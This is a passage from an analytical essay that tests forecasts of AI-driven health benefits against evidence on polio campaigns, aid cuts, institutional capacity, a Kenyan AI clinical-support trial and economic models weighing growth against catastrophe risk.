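| 2020 | 56 | 84 | 140 |
| 2021 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
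| 2022 | 2 | 20 | 30 |
| 2023 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2024 | 25 | 74 | 99 |
| 2025 | 21 | 31 | 52 |
| 2026 | 42 (to 25 October) | 11 (to 1 December) | at least 53 |

The nine cases outside the two countries were in Malawi and Mozambique in 2021 and 2022. Amodei's "less than 100" was only just correct when he wrote it in October 2024, since that year ended with 99 cases. The *Annual Report* of the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI) gives the end of 2026 as the target for certifying the world free of wild polio, but GPEI will miss it.

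Polio is hard to eradicate because only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis. The virus can spread through a district for months before anybody notices, so vaccinators have to reach nearly every young child, several times, in places where nobody seems ill.

The main obstacle to polio vaccination in Afghanistan is now access to children. The Taliban restricted and sometimes banned vaccination during their insurgency but allowed national campaigns after they took power in 2021, according to ABC Color's *Los talibanes vacunan a 12,8 millones de niños contra la polio* (2026). In autumn 2024 they stopped vaccinators from going house to house, so parents had to bring their children to mosques and other sites. Many families can't do this, according to a former UNICEF officer quoted in VOA's *Polio vaccination campaign begins in Afghanistan, as cases surge* (2026). He also mentions malnutrition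 and a shortage of women vaccinators.

Afghan health authorities have another explanation, the mass return of refugees from Pakistan, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026). An adviser in Kabul told VOA that returning families do miss vaccinations more often. But Pakistan's own cases were falling at the time, so returnees carrying the virus are less likely to have been the main cause. The ban on house visits fits the timing fairly well, even though cases dipped slightly in 2025, because it takes time for enough unprotected children to be born. Both causes probably contributed. The end of the war did not ensure that children were vaccinated, since a government in full control of its territory can also keep vaccinators out.

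Pakistan's government wants to vaccinate children against polio, and it does it well. In November 2026 its health workers reached 19.6 million children in three days, according to Arab News' *Pakistan reports ninth polio case of 2026 as vaccination drive continues* (2026). The country had about 20,000 cases a year in the early 1990s. Nine of the first 11 cases in 2026 were in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, a province where militants attack the campaign. IANS's *Pakistan reports 11th polio case in 2026 from Khyber Pakhtunkhwa* (2026) describes three days in November when gunmen there kidnapped four polio workers, killed two police officers on their way to guard a team, and kidnapped a supervisor.

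Many families also refuse the vaccine. The Tribune's *Pakistan's polio crisis deepens as vaccine refusals and public distrust persist* (2026) relays a report that tribal councils in the south of the province declared 677 boycotts of polio campaigns in 2023 to demand electricity, roads and jobs. For some families, the vaccinator is one of the few officials who visits, so refusing the drops is their best chance to get the government's attention. The CIA made the distrust worse by running a fake hepatitis vaccination drive in 2011 while looking for Osama bin Laden. Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann's *In Vaccines We Trust?* (2022) found that after the news came out, vaccination fell most in districts where Islamist parties were popular.

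A vaccine-derived form of polio also circulates in other countries. The oral vaccine contains a live, weakened virus, which can spread among unvaccinated children and regain the ability to paralyse them. WHO's *Polio Global update 05Aug2026* (2026) lists 17 wild cases and 90 vaccine-derived cases in the six months to 4 August 2026. Many of the vaccine-derived cases were in countries with armed conflicts, such as the Democratic Republic of Congo, Nigeria, Ethiopia and South Sudan. Counting both forms, the number of children polio paralyses each year is therefore well above the figure Amodei cites.

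He suggests that AI could improve the mathematical models that guide such campaigns. It probably could, but organizers already know which districts they are failing to reach, and a better model won't make the Taliban let vaccinators in. AI might, however, help design a vaccine that requires fewer visits or can't revert to a dangerous form.

### When donors leave

The effort that Amodei calls for has since shrunk. In January 2025 President Trump froze most American foreign aid. His administration then cancelled more than 80 percent of the programmes of USAID, the main American aid agency, and closed it in July. Britain, France and Germany were also cutting their aid budgets. Rotary Belux's *Polio vaccination campaign* describes the polio initiative's plan for 2026, which concentrates its reduced funds on the places at highest risk.

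The best-known estimate of the damage comes from *Evaluating the Impact of Two Decades of USAID Interventions*, by Daniella Cavalcanti and colleagues (*The Lancet*, 2025). They projected about 14 million additional deaths by 2030, with an uncertainty range of 8.5 to 19.7 million. About 4.5 million of those deaths would be among children under five.

They first compared 133 countries and territories from 2001 to 2021 to see whether fewer people died where USAID spent more per person, after adjusting for factors such as income, education and health spending. High funding was associated with 15 percent fewer deaths at all ages and 32 percent fewer among young children. They then simulated deaths up to 2030 with the funding in place and with most of it cut.

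The first step is more doubtful. USAID often worked in the same places as other donors, and in years when HIV drugs were becoming much cheaper, so a statistical comparison can credit it with lives that others saved. Adjusting for income and health spending removes only part of this problem. The projection also assumes that Congress, other donors and the affected governments will not replace much of the money. Secretary of State Marco Rubio rejected the whole idea and told Congress in May 2025 that no children were dying on his watch.

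*How Many Lives Does US Foreign Aid Save?* (2025), by Charles Kenny and Justin Sandefur of the Center for Global Development, divides American spending on each kind of programme by what it typically costs to save a life. It estimates that the aid saves about 3.3 million lives a year, half of them among people with or at risk of HIV. The method depends on cost figures from past programmes, and the next dollar may save fewer lives than the average one. Even so, its estimate is in the millions, as is the one from the cross-country comparison, though the two methods are very different.

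The results so far are partly better than the projection. Congress approved about $9.4 billion for global health in 2026, only slightly less than the year before, though an administration does not always spend what Congress approves. Most people already taking HIV drugs seem to have kept getting them, but prevention suffered more. UNAIDS reported in late 2025 that the number of people taking drugs to avoid HIV infection had fallen by 64 percent in Burundi and 38 percent in Uganda. Those who become infected as a result may not fall ill for years, so their deaths would not yet appear in any count.

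Nobody has counted the deaths directly. Most deaths in sub-Saharan Africa are never officially registered, so researchers rely on household surveys that ask mothers about children who have died. The American government funded the largest programme of these surveys until February 2025, when it cancelled the programme along with other aid programmes.

How quickly the money disappeared matters more to the forecast of AI's benefits than the exact death toll. HIV drugs are cheap, effective and simple to take, but millions of people still depended on a yearly funding decision in Washington to get them. The supply of a new AI-designed drug would face the same risk in any country that can't pay for it.

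### Rich countries

Amodei is more confident about rich countries because he thinks their governments are more responsive to their citizens and better able to run programmes that reach everyone. Several developments in the United States in 2025 and 2026 tested this view.

The US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), has to examine whatever drugs AI discovers. Amodei expects AI to greatly increase the number of candidates, including entirely new types of treatment. If an agency could decide on 50 drugs a year but received 150, after five years it would have a backlog of 500 applications, enough for ten more years of work. The FDA's capacity can grow with the number of applications, because companies pay fees that fund many of its reviewers. The government cut about 3,500 of the agency's jobs in 2025 but said it would spare those who review drugs. The FDA still approved 46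 new drugs that year, compared with 50 the year before, and introduced a scheme to decide on priority drugs within one or two months. Review is only the last part of the seven to eight years that a candidate usually spends in the system, and most of that time goes on trials.

Research funding was less stable. The National Institutes of Health cancelled thousands of grants in 2025, and the White House proposed cutting the agency's budget by about 40 percent. Congress gave it a small increase instead, which suggests that checks on a government can protect research. But in August 2025 the health department ended 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Amodei's example of fast approval relies on the same technology.

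More parents also declined vaccines that had been available for decades. The share of American children starting kindergarten with both doses of the measles vaccine fell from 95.2 percent in 2019–20 to 92.5 percent in 2024–25, below the level of about 95 percent needed to prevent outbreaks. The United States had more than 2,200 measles cases in 2025, the most since 1992, and Canada lost its official measles-free status that November. In January 2026 the American government cut the number of vaccines it recommends for every child from 17 to 11, and medical associations challenged the change in court.

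In 2024 Amodei wrote that movements against technology had been "more bark than bite", because most people adopt a useful technology when the choice is theirs, but that collective political decisions can hold a technology back. Vaccines now face both individual refusal and political opposition. More than nine in ten American parents still vaccinate their children, but measles is so contagious that it can return when only a minority refuse. A cancer drug would be less vulnerable to refusal, because a patient who declines it doesn't endanger others.

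The losses in the United States show that wealth alone doesn't guarantee the institutions a forecast relies on. They don't make the country a failing state, and most are reversible.

### How fast institutions can change

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think institutions will determine how fast AI transforms society. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish inventing a method from building useful products with it, and both from diffusion, the spread of those products through the economy. AI may greatly speed up invention, but diffusion can go no faster than people, organisations and laws adapt.

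Their main historical example is electricity. Factory owners gained little when they replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came about 40 years later, after they redesigned buildings, production lines and jobs around many small motors. In medicine, safety concerns add further delay, with good reason. A widely sold program for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests, but missed two-thirds of the cases when outside researchers tried it in a hospital.

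If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, 5 to 10 years is too short for half of the benefits to reach even rich patients, let alone poor ones. The evidence on past technologies is more mixed. Coefficient Giving cites research by Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri on 25 technologies in 139 countries over two centuries. It found that new technologies have reached poor countries with shorter and shorter lags, about six years for the internet, but that the gap between rich and poor countries in how intensively people use them has widened. Amodei's figure looks reasonable if a benefit counts as delivered once the first clinics have it, but optimistic if most patients must receive it.

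Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about countries whose institutions are slow because they check things. Where regulators don't function, new products can spread faster, including useless ones. The World Health Organization estimated in 2017 that about one in ten medical products in low- and middle-income countries was substandard or fake. Patients who have bought fake malaria pills have less reason to trust new treatments.

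### Going around the state

The best reply for Amodei is that technology can sometimes spread without the state. His example is mobile phones, and Somalia offers an even better one. After its government collapsed in 1991, competing private companies built phone networks with some of the cheapest calls in Africa. In neighbouring Kenya, Tavneet Suri and William Jack's *The Long-Run Poverty and Gender Impacts of Mobile Money* (2016) estimates that sending money by phone had lifted about 194,000 households out of poverty. An AI adviser could reach people over the same networks.

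Phones spread this way because customers pay for them and can see at once whether they work. Few parents can tell so easily whether a vaccine works, and the poorest can't pay for it. Armed groups and governments can also switch a network off, as the Taliban did across Afghanistan for about two days in autumn 2025.

Medicines that require a single visit have a good record even in war. The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in October 1977, while the country was at war with Ethiopia. One dose of the vaccine was enough, and the vaccine survived heat. The disease also caused a visible rash, so vaccinators could find the infected and protect the people around them. Polio has none of these three advantages. Short truces can help health workers deliver vaccines, but they don't meet the needs of patients who require treatment every day, such as diabetics who depend on insulin. In September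 2024, pauses in the fighting in Gaza let health workers give more than 550,000 children a dose of polio vaccine within two weeks.

The reply is therefore strongest for treatments that work after one dose, don't need refrigeration and require little work from a clinic. AI developers and their funders could aim for such treatments. A company selling to rich hospitals has little reason to develop them, so someone else would have to pay.

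### AI in Kenyan clinics

Technology might also strengthen weak health systems. The most informative test so far was at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi where clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, treat most patients. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied AI Consult, a tool that used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The tool checked the clinician's notes in the background during a visit, and the clinician made every decision. It showed a green light for no concern, yellow for advice, and red for a warning that the clinician had to read before going on.

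Penda gave the tool to about half of its clinicians. The study covered 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians at 15 clinics, and independent doctors checked the records for errors.

| Outcome | Result with the tool |
|---|---|
| Errors in taking the patient's history | 32 percent fewer |
| Errors in diagnosis | 16 percent fewer, or one avoided in about every 18 visits |
| Errors in treatment | 13 percent fewer, or one avoided in about every 14 visits |
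| Patients who later said they felt no better | 3.8 percent, against 4.3 percent without the tool, which could be chance |

The clinicians also seem to have learned from it, because the share of visits that began with a red warning fell from 45 to 35 percent. The researchers found no case in which the advice caused harm.

This is encouraging, and the errors matter. If a 16 percent reduction means one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits, clinicians without the tool made such an error in about a third of visits. But the study doesn't show that patients got healthier. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so a follow-up call could easily miss a real benefit. The doctors also judged written records, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes may improve the records more than the care. Several of the researchers work for OpenAI, which has an interest in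 the result.

Penda is also far from being a failing health system. It had used electronic records since 2017 and had a team working on quality, and Kenyan authorities reviewed the study. Clinicians had to open an earlier version of the tool themselves and used it in only about 60 percent of visits, and Penda had to redesign it and encourage its use. Before any of this, simple automatic reminders without AI, together with other improvements, had raised the share of care that followed national guidelines from 40 to over 90 percent. Korom and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle to AI in health is now putting models to use rather than their quality, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

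AI Consult advises clinicians, and many public clinics don't reliably have one present. In *Missing in Action* (2006), Nazmul Chaudhury and colleagues reported that 35 percent of health workers were absent during surprise visits to clinics in six developing countries.

Technology can reduce this kind of failure if the government wants it to. *Building State Capacity* (2016), by Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar, reports on a large randomised trial in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, where officials began paying welfare through cards that checked fingerprints. People received their money sooner, and more of what the state was already spending reached them because less was stolen on the way. Senior officials supported the cards throughout, although some local officials lost income because of them.

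A trial in Rajasthan, another Indian state, began just as well. Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and Rachel Glennerster describe it in *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (2008). A charity had nurses use machines to stamp the time and date on a card to prove they were at work, and the government agreed to cut the pay of those who were often absent. Attendance rose sharply for about six months. The machines continued to record who was there, but the local health administration began to excuse more and more absences. After 16 months, nurses in the trial came to work no more often than nurses outside it.

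## Calculations that include both the benefits and the dangers

People who write visions of AI abundance usually put figures on the benefits but describe the dangers in words. The mathematics for combining the two is simple, but nobody knows the right numbers to enter. Economists have also built models that weigh faster growth against the risk of catastrophe. The results depend heavily on which benefit and which danger the economists choose to model.

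### Getting through ten years

A hazard rate is the chance in a given year that a damaging event occurs, if it has not occurred already. If the hazard rate h is the same every year, the chance of getting through T years without the event is

(1 − h)^T.

The rates in this table are illustrations, since nobody has measured the yearly chance of a great-power war or an AI-enabled coup.

| Hazard rate | Chance of 10 years without the event | Chance of 20 years without it |
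|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 90 percent | 82 percent |
| 2 percent | 82 percent | 67 percent |
| 5 percent | 60 percent | 36 percent |

Amodei objects to treating AI as a roll of the dice with fixed odds, but the formula can allow for human choices. If a treaty halved a 2 percent annual risk of catastrophe after five years, the chance of avoiding one for ten years would rise from 82 to 86 percent.

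The result is the chance that stability lasts, which is the missing term in calculating the chance of a benefit. In the earlier example, both cures have an 80 percent chance of arriving if stability lasts. If it doesn't, the fragile cure has a 10 percent chance and the robust cure 60 percent. Raising the hazard rate from 2 to 5 percent lowers the fragile cure's ten-year chance from 67 to 52 percent, but the robust cure's only from 76 to 72 percent. So someone who doesn't know the true hazard rate can still tell that the fragile cure depends on it more.

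### Dangers with common causes

Suppose there is a 90 percent chance of avoiding each of the four dangers throughout the forecast period. If the dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding all four is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent.

The dangers of misuse, war and failing government are not independent. A war gives a government reasons to automate its army and suspend ordinary law, which makes a coup easier. War also takes money away from clinics and police. Small wars can also lead to larger ones. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) concludes that more frequent and intense small wars would probably make a great-power war more likely as AI advances, but its conclusion about how much arms races would add is less certain.

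To see how this changes the result, suppose a great-power war has a 10 percent chance, and that each of the other three dangers has a 50 percent chance if war breaks out. For each of those three to have a 10 percent chance overall, its chance in peacetime must be about 5.6 percent. The chance of avoiding all four is then

0.9 × 0.944³ ≈ 76 percent.

This is better than 66 percent because the disasters tend to happen together, which leaves more futures with none. But the chance that all four happen rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 80, which is bad for benefits that rely on a backup. For example, a charity can deliver vaccines when a health ministry collapses, but perhaps not during a war and an epidemic.

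The improvement also disappears if the original estimates were for peacetime. If war has a 10 percent chance, and a coup has a 10 percent chance in peace and 50 percent in war, the overall chance of a coup is 14 percent. If the same figures apply to bioweapons and state failure, the chance of avoiding all four dangers falls back to 66 percent. Anyone who combines separate estimates therefore needs to know what each one assumed about the other dangers.

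Preventing one danger can also make another more likely. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that catastrophic misuse may become more likely if people learn that an AI takeover is unrealistic. Similarly, a ruler who replaces soldiers with machines may prevent a civil war but make a coup easier.

The dangers also depend on the benefits. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether the race for human-level AI could itself lead to war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that growth might instead promote peace by making goods less scarce, and that AI could help monitor arms control agreements. In either case, the hazard rates of past decades are a poor guide to a decade with powerful AI.

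### When progress takes less time

A faster route to the benefits can be safer even if each year is more dangerous. Suppose that 50 years of medical progress would normally take 50 years, with a 1 percent hazard rate. The chance of getting through them is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent. If AI compresses the same progress into ten years, the chance stays the same as long as the yearly hazard is no more than

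1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9 percent.

AI could therefore make each year almost five times as dangerous without reducing the chance that people reach the cures. People would also get the cures 40 years earlier, while many of today's patients are still alive. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains the same reasoning in words, saying that faster growth may bring bigger yearly risks but fewer years of risk.

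However, this calculation ends when the cures arrive, and the dangers may continue after that. If the hazard stayed at 4.9 percent a year, the chance of getting through all 50 years would be only 8 percent. Even if it returned to 1 percent after the first ten years, the chance would be 40 percent, compared with 61 percent without the acceleration. To keep the benefits as well as reach them, people would need the hazard to fall to almost nothing once the cures arrive.

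The economist Philip Trammell and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner have studied when that might happen. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, model existential risk, which means human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. In their simplest version, the hazard depends only on how advanced technology is. Total risk is then

the sum, over all levels of technology, of (yearly hazard at that level × years spent there),

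and the chance that humanity never suffers such a catastrophe is e^(−total risk). Moving faster reduces the years spent at each level. If the hazard never falls towards zero, a catastrophe happens eventually at any speed. If it does fall far enough, moving faster makes survival more likely. Standing still is not safe either. If the world somehow returned to 1924, they argue, it would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the past century again.

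They also explain why the hazard might fall. As people get richer, they gain less from consuming more and have more to lose by dying, so a sensible government spends more on safety. Risk rises with technology and then falls, much as pollution can rise and fall as a country develops. In their main simulation, with a hazard of about 0.1 percent a year today, humanity has a 65 percent chance of long-term survival. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

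This argument needs three assumptions, all of which are doubtful for the dangers considered here.

The first assumption is that protection speeds up along with everything else. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which technology accelerates but safety improves only as time passes, and the chance of survival falls to zero. Governments may be closer to this example than to the main model, because parliaments and health ministries adapt much more slowly than AI research advances.

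The second is that most of the danger comes from having a technology rather than from introducing it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calls these state hazard and step hazard. The ability to make a pathogen is a state hazard, because somebody could misuse it in any year. A shift in military power that frightens a rival is closer to a step hazard. If developing technology five times faster makes each year five times as dangerous, total risk stays the same. If it makes each year 25 times as dangerous, because nobody has time to study one step before taking the next, total risk is five times as high.

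The third assumption is that governments respond sensibly as danger grows. Trammell and Aschenbrenner grant that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their conclusion. A coup or a contest between great powers could be such a failure. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 online discussion of an early draft, one participant objects that fear of being conquered can lead countries to spend on dangerous technology no matter how rich they are. The model leaves out this fear because it has a single planner with no rivals.

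A newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Popular accounts sometimes leave out the conditions. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a blog post for business executives, claims that people can outrun risk. Yet it also quotes the paper's explanation that faster growth increases the risk from experiments if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments.

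### How much risk the benefits are worth

A different question is how much danger people should accept in return for the benefits. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but brings a 1 percent chance of human extinction for each year of use. People should keep using it until

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly extinction risk.

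The right-hand side is 10. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or about six times average consumption of about $40,000. Using AI is therefore worth the risk until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times what they consume.

How long that takes depends on how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being, however rich the person is. If γ is 2, well-being has an upper limit. On Jones's scale, life at today's average American consumption is worth 6, and infinite consumption would raise that to only 7.

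| γ | Best length of use at 1 percent yearly risk | Consumption afterwards | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33 percent |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times today's | 4 percent |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times today's | 2 percent |

If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the right-hand side falls to 5, which is below the current value of 6, so people should not use the AI at all. This is true for all three values of γ. Jones says both risk rates are "completely made up" and uses them to show how much the answer depends on small changes in numbers that nobody knows.

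His calculation also suggests that rich and poor people would judge the same gamble differently. If γ is 2 and the yearly risk is 2 percent, someone with half the average American's consumption should accept the gamble until their consumption has risen by about 70 percent. But this assumes that the growth reaches them, and people under a failing government might receive little of it while still sharing the risk of extinction.

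The answer changes if people live longer. In a second model, Jones treats extinction as a one-time risk that people take when they adopt AI, and calculates the highest risk worth taking. In both cases in this table, AI raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year.

| γ | Highest acceptable risk if AI brings only growth | Highest acceptable risk if AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.9 percent | 29.0 percent |
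| 3 | 1.9 percent | 26.5 percent |

Extinction takes away years of life and medicine adds them, so both can be measured in the same units. Halving the death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, for example, doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Additional years of life also lose value more slowly than additional money. Even infinite consumption would justify only a 7.1 percent risk of extinction if nobody lived longer and γ, which measures how quickly additional consumption loses value, were 2.

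These results mean that the medical promises matter far more than the promises of general wealth, but only if the medicine reaches people. Suppose everyone gets the growth but only half of the world's people live longer, which is one way to read Amodei's "maybe 50%". With γ at 2, Jones's formula then gives a highest acceptable risk of about 19 percent, instead of 29 percent if everyone lived longer.

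*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lets growth itself increase the chance of extinction, up to a limit. It finds that when γ is above 1, a planner should tolerate very little existential risk, however much AI speeds up growth.

### Losses that people can recover from

Both models are mainly about dangers that would wipe out humanity. Jones includes misuse among them. In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) reports that one of Jones's two worst cases is an AI-engineered virus that, in the wrong hands, could kill everyone. But most biological attacks, wars, coups and state failures would leave billions of people alive, who would still want the benefits of AI and might get them later.

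The same hazard rate means something quite different if people can recover. Suppose a cure needs N years of undisturbed work, each year of work carries a chance h of an interruption, and each interruption lasts d years. The average time until the cure arrives is

N × (1 + h × d).

If a cure needs ten years of work, and each year of work carries a 5 percent chance of a three-year interruption, the average time to a cure is 11.5 years. If an interruption ended the work permanently, there would be a 40 percent chance of no cure at all. But even an 18-month delay to a cancer cure for everyone would mean about 15 million more deaths.

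Jones's second model can also include smaller disasters, because it treats the death of 10 percent of the population like a 10 percent chance that everyone dies. The COVID-19 pandemic raised the world's yearly death rate by about 0.1 percentage points in its first two years. If biological attacks killed that many people every year, they would cancel about a fifth of the gain from halving a 1 percent death rate. Jones notes that many people consider a risk of extinction worse than smaller disasters that would kill the same number of people on average, so they would accept less risk of extinction than his model allows.

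In *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, the economist Robert Barro used the two world wars, the Great Depression and other collapses of that century to estimate how likely an economic disaster is. He defined a disaster as a fall of at least 15 percent in output per person, and found that a country had about a 1.7 percent chance of entering one in any year. The average fall was 29 percent.

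Multiplying the two numbers gives an average loss of only about 0.5 percent of output a year. But Barro (2009), in *Rare Disasters, Asset Prices, and Welfare Costs*, calculates that society would give up around 20 percent of its output every year to eliminate such disasters, compared with about 1.5 percent to eliminate ordinary booms and recessions. The figure is so high partly because people dislike large losses much more than they like equally large gains, and partly because the model has no recoveries, so each disaster leaves the country permanently poorer.

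Actual countries do recover from economic disasters, though usually not completely. *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters*, which uses more than a century of data from 24 countries, finds that people later regained roughly half of the consumption they had lost.

The table shows roughly what income per person would be after ten years if AI raised growth from 2 to 10 percent a year and a disaster cut income by 29 percent.

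| What happens | Income after ten years, compared with today |
|---|---|
| No AI boom and no disaster | 1.22 times |
| AI boom, no disaster | 2.59 times |
| AI boom, disaster, half of the loss recovered | 2.22 times |
| AI boom, disaster, no recovery | 1.84 times |
| Disaster also ends the AI boom after five years, no recovery | 1.26 times |

If AI-driven growth continues after a typical disaster, people lose part of the gain from AI. If the disaster also ends that growth, for instance because a war has destroyed the chip factories, people end up hardly richer than they would have been without AI. Damage to the source of growth can therefore matter more to a forecast of abundance than the immediate loss.

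Barro's method uses average national consumption per person, so it doesn't count the people who died or show who lost what. If a new ruler withholds a cure from a fifth of the population, the average benefit falls by a fifth, but the people denied the cure lose the entire benefit.

Putting every danger into dollars doesn't make them comparable. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) estimates that an engineered pandemic could cost $120 trillion and a conflict between the United States and China $5.5 trillion. The pandemic figure averages two estimates that value each death at $50,000, which implies 2 billion and 2.8 billion deaths. Jones starts from about $10 million for an American life, 200 times as much. The conflict figure covers only disrupted trade, not the direct costs of fighting. The large gap between the two figures is therefore little help in judging which danger is worse.

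Some losses short of extinction could also be permanent. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue in *Beyond existential risk* that institutions and the distribution of power can become locked in. If an AI-enabled coup had this effect, its victims might never recover what they lost, and the calculation for delayed benefits would be far too optimistic for them.

### Adding rivals and institutions

Recent models have begun to explain where the hazard rates come from. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper (Root, 2026), models the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. Cooperation would give the highest economic growth, but in the simplest version of the game the two countries sabotage each other. If this is right, a forecast that assumes the highest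 growth also assumes that they cooperate.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a similar result for safety. Each country's security equals its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a country that slows down to make AI safer becomes less secure if its rival doesn't slow down too. Both then reduce safety work to the minimum. The equation leaves out any harm that unsafe AI would do to security, and including it might make the result less pessimistic.

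Competition between companies can have the same effect. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that when the market is large enough, companies race to build human-level AI even though they can expect to be worse off if they succeed, so larger promised benefits could increase the danger. They also find that mergers, binding commitments, cautious public entry into the race and similar measures can help in some circumstances, which means the risk depends on institutions as well as technology.

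Gan's model measures both the danger and the loss to customers. The catastrophe it considers is loss of control over AI, and it includes rivals only as a limit on how long development can be delayed. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the chance of catastrophe at 75 percent if development goes at full speed. In one of Gan's cautious plans, the chance falls to 8 percent, while customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. Ignoring any services received before a catastrophe, customers can expect about 80 percent of the full value under the cautious plan and 25 percent at full speed. But the cautious plan gives up all the value from the first two years, so it would not help someone who needs a treatment within that time.

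These models describe the people who build AI in more detail than the people it is supposed to benefit. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) proposes separate accounts of health, security, the resilience of institutions and who receives what. A forecaster could then report that a country had grown richer while its clinics had stopped working.
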